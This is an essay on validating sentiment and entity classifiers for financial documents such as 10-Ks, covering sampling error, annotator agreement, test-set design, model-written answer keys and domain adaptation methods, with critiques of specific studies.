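Sample size limits what anyone can conclude. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

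An accuracy of 90% on 300 sentences is uncertain by about 3.4 points either way. Recall is much less certain, because only the truly positive sentences count towards it. If one sentence in ten is positive, the 300 sentences contain 30 positives. A recall of 69%, the figure for Azimi and Agrawal's network on positive sentences, would then be uncertain by about 16.5 points, so the true value could plausibly be between 52% and 86%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 330 positive sentences, or 3,300 sentences drawn at random. *Validating automated content analyses*, a worked tutorial, uses 30 texts, which is enough to learn the method but would leave an accuracy of 90% uncertain by 11 points.

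The formula assumes independent items, but sentences from one filing are not independent, since a company repeats its own wording and odd terms. Survey statisticians multiply the margin of error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of sentences per filing and $\rho$ measures how alike the errors within a filing are. If $\rho$ is 0.05 (an assumed value), 300 sentences from 30 filings give a margin of 4.1 points instead of 3.4, and 300 sentences from three filings give 8.3.

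When the interesting class is rare, researchers often run the tool first and label a larger share of the sentences it flags. This saves a lot of work, but they then have to weight the results to represent the full collection. Suppose a tool flags 500 of 10,000 sentences as positive. Annotators label 200 of the flagged sentences and find 150 correct, then label 300 unflagged ones and find 6 positives the tool missed. Counting only the labelled sentences gives a recall of 150 out of 156, or 96%. But the 500 flagged sentences contain about 375 positives, and the 9,500 unflagged ones about 190, so recall is about 66%. Even that estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 6 missed positives, and the data are compatible with a recall anywhere from 48% to 84%.

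### Measuring agreement between annotators

Annotators have to work separately, or their agreement partly reflects their conversations. Martinelli and colleagues gave each expert 20 separate documents and 5 that all of them labelled, and told them not to consult each other until they had finished. The shared documents let them measure agreement without having every document labelled several times. *Automated Text Classification of News Articles* (2021) supports this design, finding that for a fixed number of labels, more documents are better than more annotators per document. A gold standard still needs some overlap, because disagreement can't be detected on a document that only one person has labelled.

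Suppose two annotators label the same 100 sentences from 10-Ks (the counts are invented).

| | Second: negative | Second: neutral | Second: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: negative | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| First: neutral | 4 | 70 | 4 | 78 |
| First: positive | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 14 | 77 | 9 | 100 |

They agree on 85 sentences. But both call most sentences neutral, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

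$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each annotator assigned labels at random while keeping their own label proportions. In this example, $p_e = 0.14 \times 0.14 + 0.78 \times 0.77 + 0.08 \times 0.09 = 0.627$, so kappa is $(0.85 - 0.627)/(1 - 0.627)$, or 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

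If the three classes were equally common, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Kappa therefore tends to be lower on filings, where most sentences are neutral, than on a balanced collection with the same agreement, so it helps to publish the full table next to it. For PhraseBank, the 74.9% average agreement between pairs of annotators corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.55, if the sentences each pair labelled had the same mix of classes as the whole set.

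Krippendorff's alpha is a more general measure:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between labels that different people gave the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and the researcher chooses the distances. If every disagreement counts equally, the 100 sentences give an alpha of 0.60, the same as kappa. If a disagreement between positive and negative counts four times as much as one between either and neutral, alpha rises to 0.66, because the two annotators never disagreed in that way.

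Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommends a value of at least 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The two invented annotators fall short, so the researcher should review the 15 sentences they disagreed on and revise the codebook. Boukes and colleagues measured agreement among trained students on 148 articles that at least three of them had labelled. Even with a narrow question, the students only just met the standard on headlines, at 0.80, and their 0.69 on whole articles supports only tentative conclusions.

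Word-by-word agreement is nearly useless for names. Names make up about 6% of the words in the SEC filings that Au labelled for E-NER, so a second annotator who marked nothing would agree with Au on about 94% of the words. Martinelli and colleagues counted two annotators as agreeing only if they marked exactly the same words and gave them the same type. Their seven experts reached a kappa of 0.88 to 0.89 on names, but 0.43 on the relations between names.

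Martinelli and colleagues also trained 40 master's students of terminology as annotators. On documents that experts had already labelled, the students' kappa against the experts was 0.50. They call this acceptable for names, but they kept the students' labels out of the test set, which suggests they would not have relied on them for scoring.

The experts' agreement figure may be somewhat inflated. A tagging model had marked likely names before they started, which cut the time per abstract from about 30 minutes to between 10 and 15. People who start from the same suggestions tend to choose similar labels, including the same mistakes.

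Even good annotators disagree. A majority vote settles disputes if there are enough annotators, as there were for PhraseBank. Otherwise a senior person decides, preferably after hearing the reasons. The researcher should compute agreement from the original labels, because labels that people have already discussed will almost always agree. Labels are worth reviewing even when agreement is high. Two of Martinelli and colleagues' experts reviewed all the documents from the first round and corrected or removed 204 names. About a third had the wrong boundaries, another third had the wrong type, and the rest were too generic to count under the guidelines.

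### What went wrong with crowd workers in E-NER

Au and colleagues chose seven classes of name with the help of the law firm Clifford Chance, wrote definitions and guidelines, and sent the filings to a commercial crowdsourcing platform, where three workers labelled each document independently. The three sets of labels differed widely. Au and colleagues accept that their instructions may have been poor, but they believe the task is too difficult for people without expertise, so Au labelled all the filings alone.

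They report no agreement figure or breakdown by class, so it is hard to know which explanation is right. If the workers mostly disagreed about where long names end, a clearer boundary rule might have been enough. If they could not tell a government body from a court, the team would have needed annotators with legal training or fewer classes. A pilot of a few hundred sentences, with kappa computed for each class, would have shown which problem they had.

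*The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) found that crowd workers were about as good as trained coders at annotating headlines. That result may not hold for a fund prospectus, which is longer than a headline and not written for the general public.

With a single annotator, it is unclear whether anyone else following the same guidelines would produce the same labels. Slips also go unnoticed, as they did in OntoNotes. The high score of a BERT tagger trained and tested on E-NER is some evidence that Au was consistent, since a tagger cannot learn random slips. But it can learn an annotator's habits, so if one person always includes "the" in a court's name, the tagger will do the same and the scoring will count it as correct.

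The check would have taken little work. If a second person had labelled 500 of the sentences, they would have covered about 380 names, enough for a usable estimate of agreement.

### Scoring the tool once

Sentences used to choose a model, a threshold or the wording of a prompt no longer provide a fair test. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings on 300 sentences and each has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 93% by luck. In practice the errors overlap, so the bias is smaller, but it is always upward. The usual remedy is to split the gold standard in two, make every choice on one part, and score the final tool on the other. All sentences from a filing should go in the same part, so that repeated names and boilerplate don't give away the answers.

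For a tagger, the researcher also has to decide what counts as a correct name. In a passage with ten names, a tagger might mark ten phrases. Six match the gold standard exactly. Two have the right type but the wrong boundaries, such as "Marlow Tools" for "Marlow Tools Inc.". One has the right boundaries but the wrong type, and one is not a name at all.

| Rule for a match | Matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|
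| Exact boundaries and right type | 6 | 60% |
| Overlapping boundaries and right type | 8 | 80% |
| Exact boundaries, any type | 7 | 70% |
| Overlapping boundaries, any type | 9 | 90% |

Whether a tagged name must match the human annotation exactly depends on how the tagger will be used. Partial matches are good enough for counting how often filings mention a supplier, because dropping "Inc." barely affects the count. But replacing names with code numbers to hide identities requires exact boundaries, because half a name left in the text can identify the person.

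Scores for each class matter just as much. Boukes and colleagues included a deliberately crude tool that labelled a headline negative if it contained the word "recession" and neutral otherwise. Only six of the 4,640 headlines contained the word, yet the tool was right 43% of the time. LIWC, a dictionary developed by psychologists, was right 48% of the time, and its scores for each class show why it did little better.

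| Students' label | Headlines | LIWC precision | LIWC recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1,524 | 62% | 19% |
| Neutral | 2,008 | 46% | 86% |
| Positive | 1,108 | 52% | 20% |

LIWC detected only 19% of the headlines that expressed any view of the economy. An analyst interested only in bad news would learn more from that figure than from any overall score.

### Why a balanced test set misleads

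Many researchers build a test set with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant items. This keeps sampling error low for a rare class with little labelling, but the measured precision applies only to a collection with the same even mix.

Zafar (2025), in *FinAI-BERT*, fine-tuned BERT to find sentences about artificial intelligence in 669 annual reports of US banks. The data consist of 793 sentences about AI and 793 others, and Zafar held out a fifth of them, 318 sentences, as the test set. The accuracy was 99.37%, or 316 out of 318. (The paper also describes perfect results on 231 and 159 sentences, which add up to 390, so its figures do not agree with one another.)

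To see what such a score would mean on whole reports, let sensitivity be another name for recall, specificity the share of irrelevant sentences that the tool leaves alone, and $\pi$ the prevalence, the share of sentences that are truly relevant. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}$$

Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 99.4%, and that 1% of the sentences in a report are about AI. The 1% is an assumption, since Zafar does not report the real share. Among 100,000 sentences, the tool would produce these results:

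| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About AI | 994 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Not about AI | 594 | 98,406 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,588 | 98,412 | 100,000 |

On the balanced test set, the tool has a precision of 99.4%. If only 1% of sentences were AI sentences, 994 of the 1,588 flagged sentences, about 63%, would be right. The real share may well be below 1%, because the 669 reports yielded only 793 distinct AI sentences, little more than one each, though this count leaves out repeats. At 0.1%, precision would be 14%.

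The test is also too small to measure specificity precisely enough for this calculation. A tool that makes no false alarms on 159 irrelevant sentences, half of the 318, could still have a true false-alarm rate of 1.9%. At that rate and a prevalence of 1%, precision would be about 35%. The published result is therefore compatible with anything from nearly all of the tool's flags being right to most of them being wrong.

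The labels raise a further doubt, because a classifier can do very well on them by relearning a list of keywords. Zafar provisionally labelled every sentence that contained a keyword such as "machine learning" as AI-related and all the others as not, then checked the results by hand. A random forest, an older method that here used only word frequencies, reached 99%. The test contains few sentences that would be hard in practice, such as one that describes an AI system without the usual terms. Labelling a random sample of sentences from the reports, plus a few hundred that the tool flags, would test both the tool's precision and the keyword list.

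### How ready-made tools compare with human coders

Communication researchers have tested downloaded sentiment tools against a large body of human labels, a comparison that finance lacks. The five ready-made tools that Boukes and colleagues tested came from domains far from economic news. SentiStrength's developers had tested it on MySpace comments, for example, and Pattern's developers had used 14,000 Dutch book reviews. The table gives each tool's agreement with the student coders as Krippendorff's alpha.

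| | Headlines | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| SentiStrength | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Pattern | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Polyglot | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| DANEW | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| List of 65 words for economic news | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Average of four tools | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Students with one another | 0.80 | 0.69 |

None of the tools comes near the 0.667 needed for even tentative conclusions. The 65-word list that Boukes and a co-author had drawn up for an earlier study of economic news did better on whole articles than three of the five large dictionaries, and about as well as Polyglot, whose lexicon includes words from the 100,000 most frequent in Dutch. A dictionary's relevance to the subject seems to matter more than its size.

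The whole-article figures probably overstate how well the tools perform. Boukes and colleagues tested only the 1,426 of 5,806 articles that made a judgement about the economy, reasoning that the tools would otherwise be searching for a tone that did not exist. A researcher who ran one of these tools on a news archive would also get scores for the other three quarters, and would not know which to ignore. The neutral sentences in a 10-K present the same difficulty.

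*The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) also used Dutch economic headlines to compare dictionaries, trained classifiers and people. People did best, whether they were trained coders or crowd workers. Deep learning classifiers did worse than people but much better than the dictionaries, none of which came close to an acceptable level. The comparison predates current large language models, so the ranking of machines and people may have changed, but the advice to validate every tool before using it does not depend on the ranking.

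Some researchers try to avoid hand-labelling by running several tools and checking that they agree. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021), in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using ‘off-the-shelf’ dictionaries*, computed 37 dictionary scores for 2.2 million New York Times articles from 1980 to 2006 and, having no human labels, compared the scores with one another. The typical correlation was 0.07 between two scores for positive tone and 0.10 between two for negative tone. Some of these dictionaries were never meant to measure sentiment, which lowers the figures. Scores that did agree often did so for trivial reasons. The positive and negative word counts from the General Inquirer, an early program with word lists from Harvard, had a correlation of 0.85 because both counts rise with article length.

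Chan and colleagues tested whether each score helped predict the US president's approval rating. Nine of the 37 did so at the usual level of statistical significance, so a researcher could pick a dictionary that supported a favourite theory. The length of the articles was also a significant predictor, and an unadjusted word count would go wrong in the same way on filings. Chan and colleagues recommend checking a dictionary against documents from each new domain, publishing the result, and never using several dictionaries to test the same hypothesis.

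Researchers have been slow to follow such advice. In *The search for solid ground in text as data*, Lukas Birkenmaier and two colleagues review how researchers validate text-based measures and attribute the patchy state of validation to a lack of coherent standards. *ValiText* (Birkenmaier, 2024) offers a framework for carrying out and documenting validation, which it defines as making sure that the scores given to texts match what the researcher wants to measure. High agreement between annotators is therefore not enough, because they can agree perfectly on whether a company sounds cheerful when the research question is whether its prospects got worse.

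### Labels written by a language model

Human labels are slow and expensive to produce. Large language models now label text quickly and consistently, so their labels might serve as the gold standard instead. Gyawali and colleagues used them this way in October 2025, when they had OpenAI's o3-pro label their sentences from 10-Ks and earnings calls.

Gyawali and colleagues had annotators check o3-pro's labels on earnings calls by one of the two companies, Mativ. The annotators read each label and the model's written justification for it, then marked whether they agreed, rather than labeling the sentences themselves. They agreed more than 97% of the time. Gyawali and colleagues then treated o3-pro's labels as ground truth for the other company's earnings calls and for every 10-K sentence, without checking them.

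The 97% is probably higher than o3-pro's agreement with people labelling without help would be, because a fluent justification is persuasive, especially where two labels are defensible. The check also covered the easier kind of text. Gyawali and colleagues attribute their four tested models' lower scores on 10-Ks to denser sentences and more numbers. If 10-K sentences are harder for those models, o3-pro may also have mislabelled more of them, and errors in the answer key may explain part of the lower scores.

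In one of the study's examples, a company reports that its ratio of debt to capital was 59.0% in 2022 and 65.1% in 2021. The answer key labels this positive because the company now relies less on debt. Meta's Llama 3.3 labeled it neutral, explaining that the sentence only states two figures, and the study counts that as an error. The answer key is right if the label records what the news means for an investor, but Llama's answer would be correct under a codebook that records the attitude the company expresses. A researcher checking a classifier against human annotation has to choose between these definitions in writing before any person or model labels a sentence.

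Mistakes in a model-written answer key also distort the comparison between tools. Suppose there are two labels, the model that writes the key is wrong 10% of the time, and the tool under test is wrong 20% of the time, so its true accuracy is 80%. The tool appears to be 70% accurate if their mistakes never coincide, and 90% accurate if it repeats all of the key's mistakes. Models from one developer plausibly share some mistakes, and OpenAI's own GPT-4.1-mini scored highest of the four, with an average accuracy of 88% compared with 83% for Llama 3.3. Gyawali and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may have favoured it.

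There is still a reasonable case for using model labels. Human labels can be poor, as the crowd workers on E-NER and Martinelli and colleagues' students showed, and a current model may well do better than either. The models available at the end of 2026 are also much stronger than o3-pro. Their labels are therefore a good source of training data, where a few mistakes do limited harm, and a good first draft for human annotators. But they are not a gold standard, because measuring a model's accuracy on a particular kind of document, under a particular codebook, requires labels from people who have not seen the model's answers.

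Validation requires a modest number of human labels. Two analysts could independently label a few hundred randomly drawn 10-K sentences and measure how often they agree. After settling their disagreements, they could score the model against the agreed labels. A researcher could later use the same sentences to correct totals computed from the model's labels. Gyawali and colleagues' 10-K test set has 305 sentences, so two people could have labelled all of it in a few days.

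## Which methods adapt a classifier to specialist documents?

It makes sense to sort adaptation methods by whether they need labelled filings, which are expensive, or only unlabelled ones, which are free. A model can learn the vocabulary and style of a 10-K from unlabelled text, but not the labelling rule, so methods that use no target labels mostly do not correct the errors caused by concept shift.

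### Rebuilding a word list from filings

Sedinkina, Breitkopf and Schütze (2019), in *Automatic Domain Adaptation Outperforms Manual Domain Adaptation for Predicting Financial Outcomes*, automatically revised the Harvard list of negative words, which Loughran and McDonald had revised by hand. They computed a vector for each word from its contexts in 60,432 10-Ks filed between 1994 and 2013, then trained a classifier to predict from the vector whether the Harvard list counts the word as negative. A word went onto the new list only if a classifier that had not seen its label gave it a probability above 0.8 of being negative.

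The procedure can override a word's original label based on the labels of its neighbours. In 10-Ks, "tax" should sit among neutral accounting terms and so drop off the negative list. The Harvard list does not count "god" as negative, but filings mostly use the word in the phrase "act of God", and its nearest neighbours are "terrorism" and "war", so the procedure added it to the new list. It also added "compromise", whose neighbours in 10-Ks include "breaches" and "jeopardize", while in general text they include "accord". The new list has 338 words, less than a tenth as many as the Harvard list.

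Filings with one standard deviation more words from the new list had stock returns 0.23 percentage points lower, relative to the market, over the four days from the filing date, compared with 0.08 points lower for Loughran and McDonald's negative list. But the regression with the new list explained only slightly more of the variation in returns, 1.05% against 1.02% with the old one. Sedinkina and colleagues did not test either list on sentences labelled by people, so nobody knows whether the new one misreads fewer sentences. The new list would still count "impair" in a statement of accounting policy.

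### Continued pre-training

Developers can also pre-train an existing encoder further on text from the target domain, such as 10-Ks. The encoder learns to predict hidden words in that text, and developers then fine-tune it on labelled examples as usual.

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested extra pre-training with RoBERTa in four domains, with two classification tasks in each. They compared the encoder without extra pre-training to three versions with extra pre-training on a large collection from the task's domain, a large collection from an unrelated domain, or only the text of the task's own training examples. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, averaged over five runs.

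| Task | No extra pre-training | Right domain | Unrelated domain | Task's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine: chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Biomedicine: role of a sentence in an abstract | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| Computer science: purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Computer science: relations between terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
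| News: extreme partisanship | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 |
| News: topic | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Reviews: helpfulness | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| Reviews: sentiment of film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 |

Pre-training on a task's own domain did not lower any score. The 12-point gain on citations is an outlier from a test set of 139 examples, and the other seven gains average about 1.4 points. The two scientific domains, whose vocabulary overlaps least with RoBERTa's original training text, gained most on tasks with a few thousand labels. Filings also have an unusual vocabulary, so they are a reasonable candidate for the method.

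Gururangan and colleagues fine-tuned every classifier in the table on labels from the domain they tested it in. The gains therefore measure how much a better encoder helps when labelled target text is available. They do not show how well a film-review classifier would work on 10-Ks if its developers adapted only the encoder. That classifier would also still lack a neutral class.

### Encoders for finance and law

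Few users need to run this second round of pre-training, because others have published encoders already adapted to finance and law. Two unrelated finance encoders are both called FinBERT. For one of them, Araci (2019) continued BERT's pre-training on Reuters financial news and then trained a sentiment classifier on PhraseBank. Fine-tuning can overwrite what an encoder learned in pre-training, so Araci changed the lower layers more slowly than the upper ones and kept most layers fixed at the start.

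In *FinBERT*, Yang, Uy and Huang (2020) pre-trained the other model on company communications. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where they worked, these were earnings calls, analyst reports and corporate filings totalling 4.9 billion tokens, which makes this model the closer match to a 10-K.

In the journal paper on that model, Huang, Wang and Yang (2023) compared it with BERT, the finance dictionary and several older methods on sentences from analyst reports that researchers had labelled. The model did best, especially on positive and negative sentences that the other methods classified as neutral. Its lead over BERT was largest when there were few training labels and when sentences contained financial words that are rare in general text. Analyst reports are still quite different from 10-Ks, because analysts, unlike the companies that file 10-Ks, are paid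 to give an opinion on the company.

For law, *LEGAL-BERT* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2020) trained models on 12 GB of legislation, court cases and contracts. One version continued BERT's pre-training on this text and another started from scratch, and both did about equally well. Compared with ordinary BERT, the legal models gained 0.2 points on sorting EU laws by subject, 0.8 and 2.5 points on two tasks with human-rights cases, and 1.1 to 1.8 points on finding names and other elements in US contracts.

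These gains look small partly because Chalkidis and colleagues also tuned ordinary BERT. They found that the usual three or four passes over the labelled data left some models undertrained, and that trying more settings improved most results substantially. If researchers tune a new encoder carefully but run the old one on default settings, they will attribute gains from tuning to pre-training. Rostam and Kertész (2025), in *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification*, reviewed 41 studies and found consistent improvements from models of this kind, but with wide variation between domains. They also warn that studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

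### Making two domains look alike

Unlike continued pre-training, domain-adversarial training uses the source labels. It combines them with unlabelled target text to train a classifier that is meant to work on both the source and the target. Researchers usually call this method DANN, after the domain-adversarial neural networks that Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues described in 2016.

The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each text into a vector $f$. A label classifier predicts the sentiment from $f$, and a domain discriminator tries to tell from $f$ whether the text is, say, a review or a filing. Each training step uses some labelled source texts and some unlabelled target texts, and computes two losses:

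$$L_{\text{label}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid f_i), \qquad L_{\text{domain}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln q(d_j \mid f_j)$$

Here $p(y_i \mid f_i)$ is the probability that the label classifier assigns to the correct sentiment of source text $i$, and $q(d_j \mid f_j)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the true domain of text $j$. The first sum covers only the source texts because the target texts have no labels.

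The discriminator changes its weights to lower $L_{\text{domain}}$. The feature extractor changes its weights to lower $L_{\text{label}}$ and to raise $L_{\text{domain}}$. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator makes this possible in a single pass. On the way forward, it hands $f$ to the discriminator unchanged. On the way back, when the training algorithm works out how each weight affects the loss, the layer multiplies the gradient by $-\alpha$. The extractor's weights $\theta$ therefore change by

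$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\alpha$ sets how much alignment counts. If the discriminator gives every text's true domain a probability of 0.9, $L_{\text{domain}}$ is 0.11. If the vectors hold no trace of the domain, the best it can do is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Training pushes the extractor towards the second case.

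The maximum mean discrepancy between the source and target vectors can also serve as a loss. The extractor learns to reduce it, and no discriminator is needed.

The discriminator does the same job as the domain classifier behind the proxy A-distance, so the method lowers the divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. But it can raise $\lambda$, which nobody can compute without target labels. If alignment gave the vectors from news and from 10-Ks the same distribution, any classifier on top of them would call the same share of sentences neutral in both. PhraseBank is 59% neutral, and Azimi and Agrawal's network classified about 83% of 10-K sentences as neutral. By that estimate, a classifier that called 59% of 10-K sentences neutral would be wrong on at least 24 in every 100.

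### Training on a classifier's own labels

In pseudo-labelling, developers train a classifier on source labels, run it on unlabelled target text, and add its most confident predictions to the training data as if they were human labels. This can teach the classifier new words. For example, if it labels a sentence positive because of "excellent", and the sentence also contains "accretive" (a finance term for a deal that raises earnings per share), the next round of training links "accretive" with positive sentiment.

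It also turns confident mistakes into training data, such as the labels that a film-review classifier gives to neutral sentences.

The main danger for an entity tagger is missing entities. In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, Graehl (2026) built a tagger for personal details using 1,652 training texts labelled by a language model, which had missed some of the entities. Treating every unmarked word as a non-entity would teach the tagger to repeat those omissions. When Graehl left the unmarked words out of the training loss, recall, measured in characters, rose by 2.8 points and precision fell by only 0.3.

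### From consumer reviews to financial news

Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, tested these methods on a shift close to the one that worries users of ready-made classifiers. They trained on 71,880 labelled Yelp and Amazon reviews, then tested on the 872 film-review sentences of SST-2 and 93 sentences from PhraseBank. They removed neutral examples, so the only labels were positive and negative.

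They kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained only a small network on top, so that any change in the score would come from the adaptation method. The encoders were three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, together with RoBERTa and FinBERT. The total loss was

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{domain}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{MMD}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

$L_{\text{domain}}$ has a plus sign because the reversal layer flips the sign for the extractor. $L_{\text{MMD}}$ is the maximum mean discrepancy. The contrastive loss uses only source labels. It pulls together the vectors of sentences with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. The last two of five passes over the data also included pseudo-labels with a confidence of at least 0.95.

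On film reviews, adaptation did nothing useful. Without it, the four encoders that Tran and colleagues compared scored between 85.6% and 92.8%, and no combination of the added losses raised any of them by more than 0.3 points. (Tran and colleagues write that all results for a given encoder lie within 0.6 points of each other. Their own table shows spreads of 2.0 points for the 4-billion model and 2.8 for FinBERT, all of it from scores below the unadapted one.)

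The results on financial news vary far more. The table gives macro F1 in per cent.

| Added losses | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B (mean of 3 runs) | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 63.2 | 42.1 | 90.2 |
| Adversarial | 38.9 | 70.8 | 42.8 | 79.6 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 44.2 | 72.8 | 33.1 | 92.3 |
| Contrastive | 54.9 | 61.3 | 39.9 | 97.8 |
| Adversarial and discrepancy | 63.7 | 66.5 | 41.2 | 89.1 |
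| All three | 53.7 | 68.9 | 42.8 | 76.3 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment helps an encoder with little training on the target domain and harms one already trained on it. They argue that adversarial training makes the network discard whatever distinguishes financial sentences from reviews, which in FinBERT is the useful information. The results support this explanation less well than the table suggests, though it is plausible and fits the theory.

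The smallest model's starting macro F1 of 30.9% is suspiciously low. About 57 of the 93 sentences are positive, so calling all of them negative would score 28%, calling all of them positive would score 38%, and tossing a coin would score about 49%. A classifier would score 30.9% if it called nearly everything negative. Adaptation may therefore have corrected a badly placed cut-off between the two classes, which is easier to fix than a lack of financial knowledge. Nobody tried moving only the cut-off.

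The test set is also very small, so each sentence changes the score by about one point. FinBERT's fall from 90.2% to 79.6% is a difference of roughly ten sentences in a single run. Tran and colleagues repeated only the 8-billion-parameter model's runs with different random seeds, and its scores had a standard deviation of up to 11.8 points. PhraseBank has nearly 2,000 positive and negative sentences, so the test could have been about twenty times as large.

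The 93 test sentences were also the unlabelled target text for the adaptation. That is legitimate for someone with a fixed archive, who would adapt to the same filings they want to score. But the test doesn't measure how the classifier would do on next year's filings, and 93 sentences are a small sample for estimating what financial news looks like.

Two training schedules gave contradictory results for the largest model. In the table, training adapted directly to financial news. In a separate run with all three losses, Tran and colleagues adapted first to film reviews and then to financial news, and the 8-billion model scored 94.4% instead of 42.8%. That gap of 52 points between two ways of running the same method is larger than any gain from the method itself. (On the longer schedule the smallest model reached 68.9%, while FinBERT got 73.1%.)

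FinBERT may also have been trained on some of the test sentences. The paper cites Araci's model, and *Sentiment Analysis of ESG disclosures on Stock Market* (2022) describes the public version of that model as trained on Reuters news and PhraseBank. If Tran and colleagues used that version, the encoder had already been trained on PhraseBank's labels, perhaps including those for some of the same 93 sentences. Its 90.2% would then show little about the effect of financial pre-training alone.

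The finding for film reviews is solid because it rests on 872 sentences and four encoders. The financial results need to be tested in a larger experiment before they are used to choose a method. Even a larger version would leave out the hardest part of the move to 10-Ks, because the experiment has no neutral sentences and a similar balance of classes in source and target.

### Labelled filings and how many to buy

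When labelled target text is available, the obvious method is ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the BERT tagger's score in the E-NER study by 35 points. An early source of such text is the FIN corpus, for which Salinas Alvarado, Verspoor and Baldwin (2015) labelled eight loan agreements filed with the SEC, five for training and three for testing. It became a standard resource because there were few alternatives, but a tagger trained on it also learns its odd rule of labelling every "lender" and "borrower" as a person.

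The best evidence on how accuracy in 10-Ks grows with the number of labels comes from Azimi and Agrawal's network, whose error fell from 21% to 10% with eight times as many training sentences. If the pattern held, reaching 5% would take another eightfold increase, to 64,000 sentences. The error would probably stop falling before then, once the remaining mistakes were on sentences that annotators disagree about.

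That network started from word vectors. A classifier built on a pre-trained encoder should need fewer labels, though nobody has published the matching curve for 10-Ks. On medical abstracts, Gururangan and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 79.3% with 500 labelled sentences and 87.2% with the full set of about 180,000. When they kept the 500 labels and used the remaining sentences, without their labels, for extra pre-training, the score rose to 83.4%, closing about half of the gap.

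For taggers, Graehl more than doubled the number of training texts labelled by a language model, from 38,700 to 88,512. The share of older human-labelled text in training also rose. F1 increased only from 74.5% to 76.3%. Graehl also cites a 2026 study by Rohith Uppala in which a multilingual encoder with roughly 100 to 1,000 labelled examples did better than OpenAI's ready-made privacy tagger under a lenient matching rule. The first few hundred labels seem to help the most, presumably because the model learns the rules of the task from them.

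### A tagger that failed on new court judgments

Good results on labelled target text can also mislead. An early version of Graehl's privacy tagger scored 86.4% on 746 development documents, which were mostly clinical but included judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Graehl then tested it on 200 passages from 20 other judgments in the same court's database, and it scored 42.5%, half the goal of 85% set beforehand. That goal was ambitious, since pairs of human annotators agreed at only 82.6% on the court cases in the development data.

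This version had learned mainly from existing human-labelled collections, whose labels Graehl had translated into a common list of 29 types. Its development documents came from collections of the same kind. The new passages were more recent, came from every section of the court, and were labelled directly under the 29-type rules. Graehl suspects that the difference in labelling mattered most, followed by the type of document and a shortage of training data, but did not test these explanations separately. Whichever mattered most, the 86.4% measured how well the tagger handled documents and labels like those in a few collections. A tagger trained and tested on one set of SEC filings could fail in the same way on another.

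Graehl had commercial language models label web pages, court judgments and medical case reports under the new rules, then trained a tagger on those labels. On the same sentences in twenty languages, scored only on the 29 types, the new tagger got 73.2% and the old one 52.5%. Some of that gain again comes from shared labeling habits, because closely related language models wrote both the new training labels and the first draft of the answer key.

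### Pooling many sources

A developer with no labels from the target domain can still train on several source domains at once, hoping that what they have in common will carry over. Mansour, Refaei and colleagues (2013) did this in *Revisiting The Old Kitchen Sink* with 25 kinds of Amazon review, plus hotel reviews and tweets. They trained a simple word-based classifier on 26 of the 27 domains and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each domain. Accuracy averaged 92.0%, compared with 92.3% for classifiers trained on the test domain itself. Accuracy was lowest on tweets, at 68.5% compared with 72.8%.

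Few words changed polarity from one kind of review to another. "Refund" was negative in every kind except gourmet food. Loughran and McDonald found the opposite in financial filings, where most of the Harvard word list's matches were wrong. Mansour and colleagues' reviews are all about whether a customer was pleased, and the test kept only those with one star or five. Adding a 28th kind of review would add vocabulary but not a neutral class or an investor's point of view.

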